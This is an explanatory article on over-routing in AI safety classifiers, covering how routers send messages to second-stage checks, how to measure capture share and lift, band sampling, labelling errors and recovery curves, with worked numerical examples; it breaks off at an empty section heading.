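# Over-routing in safety classifiers: when sending more cases for a second check stops recovering harm

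## What a safety router does and when it routes too much

Companies that run chatbots, social networks and comment sections use automated classifiers to look for harmful material, such as threats, hate speech or requests for help with a weapon. Checking every message carefully would cost too much or take too long, so many companies run a cheap classifier on everything and send only some messages on to a slower, more expensive or more restrictive step. A safety router is the rule or classifier that selects which messages to send on.

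Safety routing belongs to a wider practice of dividing work among AI models of different size and price. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish routing from cascading. Routing assigns each query to one model in a single decision. In cascading, a small model tries first, and a larger one takes over if the first result looks inadequate. Safety routers come in both forms. Unlike an ordinary model router, which has to send every query to some model, a safety router can let a clean input skip the expert classifiers altogether. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) builds this option into its design as a "null route".

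### One message through the router

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. In the first stage, a small classifier scores every message from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a greater chance of harm. This question scores 0.04. The operator has set the threshold at 0.02, and messages that score above it go to a second stage, where a larger classifier reads them together with the rest of the conversation. The larger classifier classes this question as ordinary household safety, and the chatbot answers. If the question had scored 0.01, it would have skipped the second stage.

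The cleaning question was a false positive of the first stage, meaning a harmless case that the classifier flagged. A false negative is a harmful case that scores below the threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and no threshold eliminates both unless the scores perfectly separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

The number of false positives to expect depends heavily on the harm rate, which is the fraction of cases in a group that are harmful (written π when the group is all traffic). This rate can be tiny. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. A hypothetical service with a million messages a day and a harm rate of 0.05% would receive 500 harmful messages a day. Suppose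 its router sends 10,000 messages a day to the second stage, a routed share (r) of 1%, and these include 400 of the 500 harmful ones. The router's capture share (R), also called the recall of the routing step, is then 80%, but its precision, the fraction of routed messages that are harmful, is only 4%.

Harm recovered counts only the captured harmful messages that the second stage stops and that would otherwise have gone through. If the second stage misses one in ten of the harmful messages it receives, it recovers 360 of the 400 captured.

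The natural comparison is random routing, which sends the same number of messages but picks them at random. Ten thousand random messages from this traffic would contain 5 harmful ones on average, so the router captures 80 times as many. This ratio is called the router's lift.

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about one in five messages scoring 0.2 turns out to be harmful. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) separates calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell one case from another. In the invented service, a classifier that gave every message a score of 0.0005 would be perfectly calibrated but could not pick out a single harmful message. Stretching or squeezing all the scores while keeping their order can break calibration, but it changes no routing decisions if the threshold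 moves to match. An operator who only wants to send the top 1% therefore needs just a good ordering, while one who wants to estimate from the score how likely a routed case is to be harmful also needs calibration.

### Where the routed cases go

The second stage can be a larger classifier, as in the example above. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the AI company Anthropic in which a light classifier screens all exchanges with a chatbot and passes about a tenth of them to a more accurate one. Because the first classifier escalates the exchanges it flags instead of refusing them, it can tolerate many more false positives than a classifier that blocks on its own.

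The second check can also be a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a procedure in which automated systems flag possible plans for violence, and trained staff then read the flagged activity in context and decide whether to act, escalate or dismiss it.

The router can also send a request to a different AI model, which answers in place of the one the user chose. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a request that triggers Fable 5's biology classifier goes to Opus 5, a fallback model with less biological capability. A router can also choose a model that takes more care. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a slower reasoning model.

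The effect of a false positive depends on where the router sends the case. A larger classifier uses some extra computing and may add a short delay. Human review takes staff time, and a stranger reads a private conversation. With a weaker fallback model, there is often no further check, so the harmless user gets that model's answer.

### Risky cases and unsure cases

Routers also differ in which cases they send on. One design sends the riskiest. For example, the simulation in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) ranks tweets by predicted hatefulness, sends human moderators as many of the top-ranked tweets as they have time to read, and leaves the rest up.

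The other design uses two thresholds and sends the cases that score between them, which the first stage cannot classify with confidence, for a second check. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a probe, a very small classifier that takes the internal activity of the chatbot's own model as input. They accept the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and run a full language model only on the cases in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sends the middle band to human reviewers instead, and chooses the two thresholds so that the expected number of reviews stays within a set limit.

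*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two designs on online comments. The first design ranks comments by p, the predicted probability that a comment is toxic. The second ranks them by p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. A comment with p = 0.98 comes near the top of the first queue. In the second queue, it scores 0.0196, the same as a comment with p = 0.02 and far below a comment with p = 0.5, which scores 0.25.

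Their measure of a good queue is review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong on its own. The study assumes that reviewers never err, so the combined accuracy of model and reviewers equals the model's accuracy plus the reviewed fraction times the review efficiency. For example, if a model is right on 96% of comments and reviewers see 5% of them at an efficiency of 40%, the combined accuracy is 98%. Ranking by uncertainty consistently gave a better combined system than ranking by toxicity, and raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. Ranking by toxicity had the higher review efficiency once reviewers saw a large enough fraction of comments, but its combined system was still worse.

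Reviewing the riskiest cases can still recover harm on platforms where only a human may remove a comment. In this experiment, the model's verdict stands for every comment that no human reads. If the model removes everything above 0.5, a reviewer who starts at the top of the toxicity queue sees only comments the model would have removed anyway. The reviewer can restore the harmless ones but recovers no missed harm until the queue drops below 0.5. Where only a human may remove comments, the same queue recovers harm from the first item. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest a mixed queue for such platforms.

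Whether a stopped case counts as recovered harm depends on what would have happened to it without routing. In a riskiest-first router, unrouted cases go through, so every harmful case that the second stage stops counts. In an unsure-case router, the first stage blocks the highest-scoring cases itself, so the only harmful cases that count are those it would have let through. Much of the second stage's work is clearing harmless cases that the first stage would have blocked, which is useful but doesn't count as recovering harm.

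Uncertainty is also an imperfect guide to which cases a second check will help. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pairs a small safety classifier with a larger one and trains a router to find the cases that the small one gets wrong and the large one gets right. Cases that both get wrong may look just as uncertain, but sending them to the larger classifier doesn't help. The trained router picked out the useful cases clearly better than a plain uncertainty rule did, but still far from reliably. Its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 being perfect) over six test sets was 0.50, compared with 0.35 for the uncertainty rule.

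### Over-routing and under-routing

Over-routing means sending cases for a second check when the harm it is expected to prevent is too small to justify the check. Under-routing means letting through cases that would have justified one. Both definitions depend on how much preventing harm is worth relative to a check. As a rough starting point, suppose that stopping one harmful message is worth 500 checks, and that the second stage recognises every harmful message it receives.

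Suppose the operator of the invented service lowers the threshold so that 100,000 messages a day go to the second stage instead of 10,000. The router now captures 440 harmful messages instead of 400, so the additional 90,000 checks stop 40 more, or one for every 2,250 checks. Taken together, the additional checks are not worth making. But the old threshold may still have been too high. If the first 1,000 additional messages included 4 harmful ones, stopping those 4 would justify 2,000 checks and require only 1,000, so leaving those messages out was under-routing.

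The word "expected" matters in the definition because nobody knows at the moment of routing which decisions are correct, so a check that finds nothing may still have been worth making. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies when an AI moderator should hand a decision to a human, counts every escalation of a correct decision as an unnecessary review. That is sensible after the fact, when the correct decisions are known.

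Over-routing is easy to overlook. Elbakoury and colleagues, who write about model routing in general, trace it to operators who tune routers conservatively for fear of under-routing, and note that the quality figures still look fine. Only an audit of costs or traffic shares reveals the problem. Over-routing is even harder to notice in safety routers, because lowering the threshold can never reduce the capture share. At the invented service, that share rose from 80% to 88%, and a team watching only this number would report an improvement. A missed threat may lead to a complaint or a news story, but 90,000 needless checks only make the bill larger, which people may not notice unless someone itemises it.

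Routing too many cases can also lower accuracy. Elbakoury and colleagues add that the more expensive model need not be better on every request, and the SafeRoute experiment gives an example. On one test set, the small classifier reached an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. An ideal router, which consults the large classifier only where it corrects the small one, would reach 0.81 while sending on 5.09% of cases. This router relies on the correct labels, which no real router has. Still, sending every case to the large classifier would be less accurate and more expensive than sending only the cases it corrects.

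Part of the burden of fallbacks falls directly on users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and later retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. At launch, the company had included a safety margin, choosing to flag some requests that were very probably harmless so that it would miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic defended the margin by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. If missing a dangerous request could do enough harm, a wide margin is not over-routing, however many harmless users it affects.

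### Three claims that sound alike

Critics of a safety router may say that it flags mostly harmless cases, that the last cases it routes are not worth checking, or that it does no better than chance. People move from one of these criticisms to the next, but the first does not imply either of the others. For example, a router might send 10,000 of a million messages for a second check and capture 400 of the 500 harmful ones. It flags 9,600 harmless messages, but routing 10,000 messages at random would capture only about 5 harmful ones. If the last 1,000 messages routed include 10 harmful ones, and catching each is worth 500 checks, then those 1,000 checks produce a benefit worth 5,000.

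The claim that most routed cases are harmless is the easiest to establish but the least informative, because when harm is rare, it is true of nearly every useful router. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

To show that the last cases are not worth routing, we have to look at cases near the threshold, because an average over all routed cases hides them. At the looser setting of 100,000 messages, the hypothetical router over-routes badly but still captures 440 harmful messages, compared with 50 for random selection. It needs a higher threshold, but replacing it would be wasteful.

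The claim that a router is near-random, meaning that it recovers about as much harm as random routing of the same number of cases, is the most serious of the three because the fault is in how the router orders cases, which no change of threshold can fix. The checks may still be worth making. If they take few enough resources, checking every case may be worthwhile, and then so is checking a random subset. Routers this weak have been built, at least outside safety. Elbakoury and colleagues tested a trained router on 2,500 fresh questions against blind mixing of the same two models at the same cost. The router's answers were right 96.28% of the time, compared with 96.32% for the blind mixture.

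## Estimating how much harm lies in each part of the traffic

An operator can find out how many routed messages are harmless by reading them. To find out whether the router beats random routing, the operator also needs to estimate the harm in the messages that nobody checked, because capture share and lift both depend on the harm in all traffic. At the invented service, reviewers who read all 10,000 routed messages would find 400 harmful ones. The capture share is 80% if the router missed another 100 harmful messages, but only 10% if it missed another 3,600. The review queue is the same in both cases, so the operator can't tell from reading it whether a lower threshold would catch more harm.

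Medical researchers have this problem when they test algorithms that search patient records for a disease. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice, in which clinicians review every patient the algorithm flags and few or none of the others, because chart review is slow and the unflagged group is much larger. Every patient with the disease whom the algorithm misses is in the unflagged group, so figures based only on the reviewed charts can be badly wrong. Statisticians call this partial verification bias.

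Facebook's figures suggest how large the gap can get. Rosen (2021) reported in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that, of the hate speech the company removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user complained. According to internal documents quoted in the AI Incident Database, the posts removed by AI tools accounted for only an estimated 3–5% of views of hate speech. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of all views of hate speech. Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, conceded that the 97% figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing", but objected that Facebook also fights hate speech by showing doubtful posts to fewer people.

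Overall accuracy can't replace an estimate of the harm in each part of the traffic, because a filter can be highly accurate and still miss most of the harm. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million labelled comments from news sites. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. Only 5.9% of the comments were toxic, so a filter that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate.

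### Sampling by band

The solution is to label some of the messages that the router let through, chosen at random. Uniform random sampling works, but it needs many labels when harm is rare. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules. Getting within 20% of the true figure takes roughly 100 violating videos, and for the rarer violations, uniform samples usually contained none. Wei and colleagues calculate that this precision takes about 96,000 labels at a harm rate of 0.1%, so it would take about twice as many at the invented service's rate of 0.05%.

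Band sampling, which statisticians call stratified sampling, can manage with fewer. The operator sorts the traffic by first-stage score, cuts it into bands, draws a random sample from each band and has people label it. If band h contains N_h messages, and reviewers find x_h harmful ones in a sample of n_h, the band contains an estimated N_h × x_h / n_h harmful messages. Adding up the bands gives the total, and dividing by the number of all messages gives π. One day at the invented service might look like this:

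| Band, by score | Messages | Sample | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (routed) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 400 |
| Next 9% | 90,000 | 4,500 | 2 | 40 |
| Bottom 90% | 900,000 | 15,000 | 1 | 60 |

The router's estimated capture share is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Pooling the 24,500 labels without weighting them would give 203 harmful messages, a harm rate of 0.8% instead of 0.05%, and a capture share of 200 out of 203, or about 99%.

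The classifier's score affects only how likely a message is to be sampled, and a person then judges whether the message is harmful. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise but, as Wei and colleagues point out, cannot bias it.

The standard formula for allocating labels makes n_h proportional to the band's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the band's harm rate. Here that gives about two-thirds of the labels to the bottom band, which is almost free of harm but contains 90% of the traffic. Nobody knows the harm rates beforehand, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample in each band. Their best set-up reduced labelling by up to half on the news-site comments and by 15% to 42% on six Reddit communities.

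Where to cut the bands depends on the decision the operator faces. An operator considering a small change to the threshold needs a narrow band just below it, because the average over a band of 90,000 messages can hide a riskier stretch at its top. If the bands are very narrow, however, each sample contains too few harmful cases for a reliable estimate. Liu cites textbook advice that there is little to gain beyond five to ten bands. The operator also needs the estimates for each band to plot harm recovered against routed share.

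### Samples with no harm in them

The least certain number in the table is the single harmful message in the bottom band, which represents 60 in the estimate. A sample that averages one harmful message will contain none over a third of the time, which would raise the estimated capture share to 91%. If the sample contains two, the estimate falls to 71%.

A band can contain harmful messages even if a random sample from it contains none. If a fraction p of a large band is harmful, a random sample of n messages misses all of it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Missing data as data* credits this result, called the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials with more than 30 participants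 in which nobody suffered a suspected side effect, and also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked.

Suppose a low-score band contains 30,000 messages, and reviewers label 3,000 of them and find no harm. The upper bound on the harm rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the band may still contain up to about 30 harmful messages. It may also contain none, so this result neither shows that the band is safe nor justifies routing all of it. Lowering the bound to 0.03%, or 9 messages, would take 10,000 labeled messages with no harm found. (Reviewers would then have checked a third of the band, so the exact bound would be slightly lower, about 7.)

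Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes only an upper limit for violations that are too rare to estimate precisely. The margin of error for a whole sample can also be too small, because the usual formula assigns zero uncertainty to any band where the sample contained no violations. In one of Liu's simulations, with 1,000 samples, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when no violations were found in the low-risk band. Liu recommends merging bands with no violations and using the stratified Wilson interval, which is designed for such cases.

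It is also risky to stop sampling a band because it has been clean so far. People who upload bad videos may shift to material that the classifier scores as safe. One safeguard Liu describes is to draw a fixed share of the sample, between 10% and 50%, in proportion to ordinary traffic.

### When the labels are wrong

These estimates assume correct labels. When harm is rare, even a careful labeller's mistakes about harmless messages can outnumber the real harm. Suppose 2 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a labeller recognises both but wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as harmful. There would be about ten false labels, or five for each true one, and the measured harm rate would be 1.2% instead of 0.2%. Missed harm distorts the estimate much less. A labeller who missed one of the two harmful messages and made no other mistakes would measure 0.1%.

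Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that measures harm daily on the image-sharing site Pinterest. They calculate that if 0.1% of items are harmful, wrongly marking 0.1% of the harmless items as violations makes about half of all measured violations false.

This can badly mislead anyone judging a router, because most false labels fall where most of the messages are. If the invented service's reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless messages, the bottom band will seem to contain about 9,060 harmful messages instead of 60. The capture share will seem to be under 5% instead of 80%, and the lift under 5 instead of 80. An operator who believed these figures might replace a good router, or lower its threshold to catch harm that doesn't exist.

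A second label for every message marked harmful is a fairly cheap remedy, because labellers mark few messages. Two labellers who each wrongly mark 1% of harmless messages would both mark only one in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but they probably aren't, since an ambiguous joke can mislead both. Meta sometimes has two people review a sample and a third break ties. In tests at Pinterest, using the majority vote of three human reviewers instead of a single reviewer cut the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another. Rechecking only the marked messages also won't catch harmful ones that the first labeller passed. Pinterest now uses AI models for most of its labelling and checks them against human votes. That makes large samples affordable, but an AI model's false labels do as much damage as a person's.

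An operator who knows how often labellers err can also correct the total. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true rate as (m − f) / (s − f), where m is the measured rate, f is the share of harmless cases that labellers wrongly mark as harmful, and s is the share of harmful cases that they recognise. In the example with 2 harmful messages in 1,000, m is about 1.2%, f is 1% and s is 100%, so the formula gives the true rate of 0.2%. However, the estimate of f has to be almost exact. If the operator believes that f is 1.1%, the corrected rate is 0.1%, and if the operator believes that it is 1.2%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. Estimating f to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 messages known to be harmless. Those messages must also come from the same kind of random sample, because labellers may err more on some kinds of content than on others.

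Severity grades help with borderline cases. Labellers choose from several levels instead of answering yes or no, and the operator counts only the cases above a chosen level, so a mildly rude remark need not count as harm. Labellers can still disagree about where one grade ends and the next begins, and the measured harm rate then depends heavily on the level the operator picks.

Enriched samples contain a larger share of harmful cases than ordinary traffic does. At Pinterest, sampling high-score items more heavily raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. This reduces sampling error but not labelling error, because the sample contains fewer false labels from the low-score bands, but each one counts for more after weighting. Too much enrichment can also make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, an extreme preference for high scores made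 the error margin 2.9 times as wide as a moderate preference did, because a few rarely sampled items dominated the estimate. Test cases that people write by hand have no sampling probability, so nobody can weight them to represent real traffic. They can show whether a classifier recognises a kind of harm, but not how often that harm occurs. Appeals also supply labels, but only for cases in which the system took action.

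### Weighing harm by severity

Counting harmful messages gives an insult the same weight as a credible threat. Suppose that 490 of the invented service's 500 harmful messages are insults and 10 are threats of violence, and that the operator considers a threat 100 times as bad as an insult. A router that catches 400 insults and no threats has a capture share of 80% by count, and so does one that catches 390 insults and all 10 threats. By weight, the first router's share is 27% and the second's is 93%.

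To allow for this, band sampling only needs to count each harmful case in a sample by its weight instead of as 1. The weights are a matter of judgement, and large ones make the estimate unstable. A single threat in the bottom band's sample would stand for 60 threats, or as much harm as 6,000 insults. It therefore makes sense to report the count for each grade alongside the weighted total, and to apply the rule of three separately to the most serious grade.

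Social networks often weight harmful posts by audience size. Meta bases its measure on the assumption that a violating post's impact is proportional to the number of views it gets. That is reasonable for public posts, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so harmful chatbot answers differ mostly in severity.

### Thirty responses that the filter never flagged

In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared filters that check a user's prompt, the chatbot's response or both. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts involving sexual content, hate, violence or self-harm, at four levels (Safe, Low, Medium and High). The team sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with external filtering switched off. Annotators then graded every prompt and response, including those the filters let through, and a text counted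 as harmful if it reached Medium in any category. Two annotators independently labelled 571 conversations and settled their disagreements with two further reviewers. One of the two then graded the rest under the refined guidance.

By this standard, 46 responses were harmful. The count would have been 141 if Low had also counted as harm, and 7 if only High had. Microsoft's own filter, set to flag Medium and above, flagged 120 responses, of which only 16 were harmful. It missed the other 30 harmful responses, so its capture share was 35%.

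The team then tried rewriting the flagged responses instead of blocking them, and ran the filter again on the results. Of the 120 rewritten responses, 117 passed the filter, and human reviewers judged all 117 safe. But the number of harmful responses that reached the user stayed at 30, because the rewriter received only what the filter had flagged. At least 30 harmful responses got through in all eleven versions the team tested, including those that used the large model GPT-5 as the rewriter.

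Someone who reviewed only the flagged responses would have recorded a perfect result, because the system blocked or safely rewrote all 16 harmful ones. Annotators found the 30 misses because they also read the 1,130 responses that the filter had passed.

Adding a first-stage filter on the prompts reduced the number of harmful responses that got through from 30 to 12, but the system blocked 52% of all conversations. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, since about half the prompts in this test set were harmful by design. A lower threshold for responses might also have caught some of the 30. The study doesn't show how many, because whenever the team moved the filter's threshold, it changed the definition of harm to match.

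The team also replayed 150,454 real inputs from a live service. People could not read them because of privacy rules, so an automatic grader supplied the labels. Removing the prompt filter and keeping only the response filter raised the share of shown responses that were harmful from 0.0785% to 0.0798%. The difference is about two responses, so a few grading errors could create or erase it.

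## Comparing harm recovered with the share of cases routed

After estimating the harm in each score band, an operator works out how much harm the router would capture at different thresholds. The operator starts with the highest-scoring band and moves down, keeping running totals of the routed share r and the capture share R. Plotting R against r gives the recovery curve. Marketing analysts use the same graph, called a gains chart, to decide how many customers to contact. Shmueli (2019), in *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications*, recommends it for any task where someone can act on only some of the cases. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* calls the capture share "coverage".

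Random routing appears on the graph as a diagonal line, R = r, because a random 20% of messages contains, on average, 20% of the harmful ones. The higher a router's curve rises above this line, the more the router improves on random routing.

Suppose a smaller service receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 200 are harmful, so π is 0.2%. Assume for now that its operator knows exactly how many harmful messages each band contains, and that the second stage detects every harmful message it receives.

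| Band, from the top | Messages | Harmful | Routed share so far (r) | Capture share so far (R) | Lift (R/r) | Marginal lift | R − r, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 1% | 60% | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 50 | 5% | 85% | 17 | 6.25 | 80 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 20 | 20% | 95% | 4.75 | 0.67 | 75 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 7 | 50% | 98.5% | 1.97 | 0.12 | 48.5 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 3 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.03 | 0 |

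### Lift and marginal lift

Lift, or R divided by r, is calculated over all messages routed so far. It also equals the harm rate among routed messages divided by π. For the top band, 60% divided by 1% and 12% divided by 0.2% both equal 60. *From Bounding Boxes to Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives both formulas and uses lift to test how well a quality score finds faulty image annotations. It divides by the share actually inspected, which matters for small batches. With 23 annotations and a budget of 10%, people inspect three after rounding up, so the divisor is 13%. The operator of a router should likewise divide by the share of messages actually routed, which may differ from the share intended.

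Marginal lift covers only the next band of messages in line. It is the harm rate in that band divided by π, which equals the slope of the recovery curve across the band. In the third band, R rises by 10 points while r rises by 15, so the slope is 0.67. *Gain chart and Lift chart for CART® Classification*, a guide to Minitab's statistics software, calls the two measures cumulative and non-cumulative lift.

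Suppose the operator routes the top three bands, or 20% of traffic. The policy captures 95% of the harm, with a lift of 4.75. But the third band takes up three-quarters of the checks and contains only 20 of the 190 harmful messages captured, fewer than the 30 expected in 15,000 messages drawn at random from all traffic. The overall lift doesn't show this because it averages the third band with the first 5,000 messages, which contain the other 170 harmful ones.

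This comparison is with all traffic, including the messages the router has already picked out. After the top two bands, only 30 harmful messages remain among 95,000, and a random 15,000 of these messages would include about 5 harmful ones. The 15,000 messages in the third band include 20, so the router is still ranking messages well. An operator who has decided to make 15,000 more checks should make them in the third band, but the extra checks may not be justified.

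The bands together make up all the traffic, so their marginal lifts, weighted by size, always average exactly 1. If some bands are above 1, others must be below it, however good the router is. A perfect router would put all 200 harmful messages first, so its marginal lift would be 500 for the first 0.2% of traffic and zero for the rest. A low marginal lift near the threshold is therefore no reason to replace the classifier.

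The larger service from the earlier sections also passed this point when its operator raised the routed share from 1% to 10%. Lift fell from 80 to 8.8. Routing another 9 percentage points of traffic recovered only 8 more percentage points of harm, a marginal lift of 0.89.

### Where the advantage over random routing peaks

The vertical gap between the curve and the diagonal, R − r, is the additional share of all harm that the router captures compared with routing the same number of messages at random. The largest gap in the table is 80 percentage points, when 5% of messages are routed. Adding the third band captures more harm but reduces the gap to 75 points.

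A short derivation connects this gap to the usual measures of a classifier. The true positive rate is another name for the capture share, R. The false positive rate, F, is the share of all harmless messages that the router sends on. Since every routed message is either harmful or harmless,

r = πR + (1 − π)F.

Subtracting this from R gives

R − r = R − πR − (1 − π)F = (1 − π)(R − F).

For the top two bands, F is 4,830 out of 99,800, or 4.84%. R − F is therefore 80.16 points, and multiplying that by 0.998 gives 80 points.

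Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, gives the same equation in different terms, with "informedness" for R − F and "bias" for the routed share. Medical statisticians call R − F the Youden index. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, describes it as the extra share of harmful cases reached, compared with random action that reaches the same share of harmless ones. The random policy used here is slightly different because it matches the total number of checks instead. When harm is rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so the two comparisons give almost the same answer.

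To find the peak, consider routing one more percentage point of traffic. The random line rises by one point, and the router's curve rises by the marginal lift, so the gap changes by the marginal lift minus 1. In calculus notation,

d(R − r)/dr = dR/dr − 1.

The gap between the share of harm recovered and the share of cases routed grows while marginal lift is above 1, peaks where marginal lift equals 1, and then shrinks. Once marginal lift falls below 1, each added message is less likely to be harmful than one picked at random from all traffic.

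Statisticians find the same point on the ROC curve, which plots R against F. According to *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026), the slope of that curve at a given threshold is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the score is among harmful cases divided by how common it is among harmless ones. This ratio is 1 at the threshold where R − F peaks, a condition that *Statistical inference for the two-sample problem under likelihood ratio ordering* (2022) also uses. A message with that score has the same chance of being harmful, π, as a message picked at random, so its marginal lift is 1.

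The table locates the peak only roughly, because it gives the curve only at the edges of the bands. Joining these points with straight lines assumes that the router picks at random within each band, which is correct when all the messages in a band have the same score. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which compares ways of allocating a limited number of reviews, treats ties at the edge of the budget the same way, calculating the expected result of choosing among them at random. Where scores within a band differ, a good router does better than the straight line. For example, the 3,000 highest-scoring messages in the third band might contain 12 of its 20 harmful ones. Their marginal lift would be 2, and routing them as well would widen the gap to 83 points at a routed share of 8%. An operator who saw only the band's average would have stopped at 5%.

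There may also be more than one peak. Baranovski assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm, so marginal lift can only fall as the router moves down the list. Real classifiers can violate this assumption. For example, if a new kind of scam gets low scores, marginal lift may drop below 1 and rise above it again further down, so it helps to look at the whole curve before choosing a threshold.

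The peak also isn't necessarily the best place to stop. In *Example Problem 1*, a marketing exercise from the University of Notre Dame, a company has 100,000 customers, of whom 20,000 would respond to a mailing, and a model ranks them by how likely they are to respond. The gap over random mailing peaks after the first 40% of customers, who include 79% of the responders. Only 12% of the next 10,000 customers would respond, compared with 20% of all customers, so their marginal lift is 0.6. But each item costs $1 to mail, so a response from this group costs about $8.33. If a response earns the company $20, it should keep mailing. In the message example, the third band requires 750 checks for each harmful message, and the operator can't tell from marginal lift whether that is too many.

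### Reading lift at a stated routed share

Every recovery curve ends at the same point, because a policy that routes every case captures all the harm and has a lift of 1, however good its classifier is. At a routed share of 50%, lift can't exceed 2, because the capture share can't exceed 100%. In general, lift can't exceed 1/r, or 1/π if the routed share r is smaller than the harm rate π. The lift of 4.75 at a routed share of 20% is much lower than the top band's 60, but it is close to its maximum of 5, while 60 is well short of its maximum of 100.

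Lift is therefore hard to interpret without the routed share, and neither the routed share nor the capture share is enough on its own. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a TikTok system in which a router discards 97.5% of videos and passes the rest to a large AI model. With a routed share of 2.5%, the lift could be anything up to 40. The 50,000 evaluation cases came from the router's output, so they can't show how much harm the router discarded.

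In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) judged 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and estimated that its moderation service had a capture share, or recall, of 22.2%. That would be barely better than chance if the service labelled 20% of all posts (a lift of 1.1), but far better if it labelled 0.5% (a lift of 44). The researchers also checked 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. Dividing this figure by the share of all posts that are harmful gives the lift, which could be close to 1 only if most posts on Bluesky were harmful. The service therefore misses a lot of harm but still performs far better than random selection.

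A random baseline should also route the same share of cases as the router it is compared with. In the SafeRoute experiment, Lee and colleagues included a random policy that used the large classifier half the time, whatever share of cases the trained router sent on. A hypothetical router that sent on only 10% of traffic but found 45% of the cases worth sending would seem worse than this baseline, which finds 50% on average. Random routing of 10% of traffic would find only 10% of those cases on average, so the router's lift is 4.5.

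A test set with a lot of harmful material understates lift, even when the classifier behaves exactly as it does in live traffic. Suppose half the messages in a test set are harmful, and the router with the top-two-band threshold again routes 85% of the harmful ones and 4.84% of the harmless ones. It routes 45% of the set, and its lift is 1.9 instead of 17. R − F is still 80 points, because each rate is calculated from only one kind of message. If the harmful and harmless test messages resemble the real ones, the operator can take R and F from the test and recalculate r and lift with the real harm rate.

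Researchers rarely report gains or lift. Shmueli reproduces a count of papers in the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive, between 2000 and May 2019. The count includes 98 papers that used gains or lift and 57,310 that used other measures of classifier performance. A common choice is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. Baranovski shows that AUC minus one half is the equally weighted average of R − F over all routed shares from 0 to 100%. An operator who uses AUC but will never route more than 5% of traffic is therefore judging the router mainly on thresholds they will never use.

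With straight lines between the band edges, the router in the table has an AUC of 0.95. A second router that captures 30% of the harm at a routed share of 1%, 80% at 5%, 98% at 20% and all of it at 50% also has an AUC of 0.95. An operator who can check only 1% of messages would capture half as much harm with the second router as with the first, but at 20% the second router is better. Shmueli, citing earlier work by Provost and Fawcett, warns against using the first router for the top 1% and the second for everything after that, and reading the combined result off the two curves. Each router has its own ordering, so the next messages in the second router's list may include many that the first has already sent on.

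### When the second stage misses some harm

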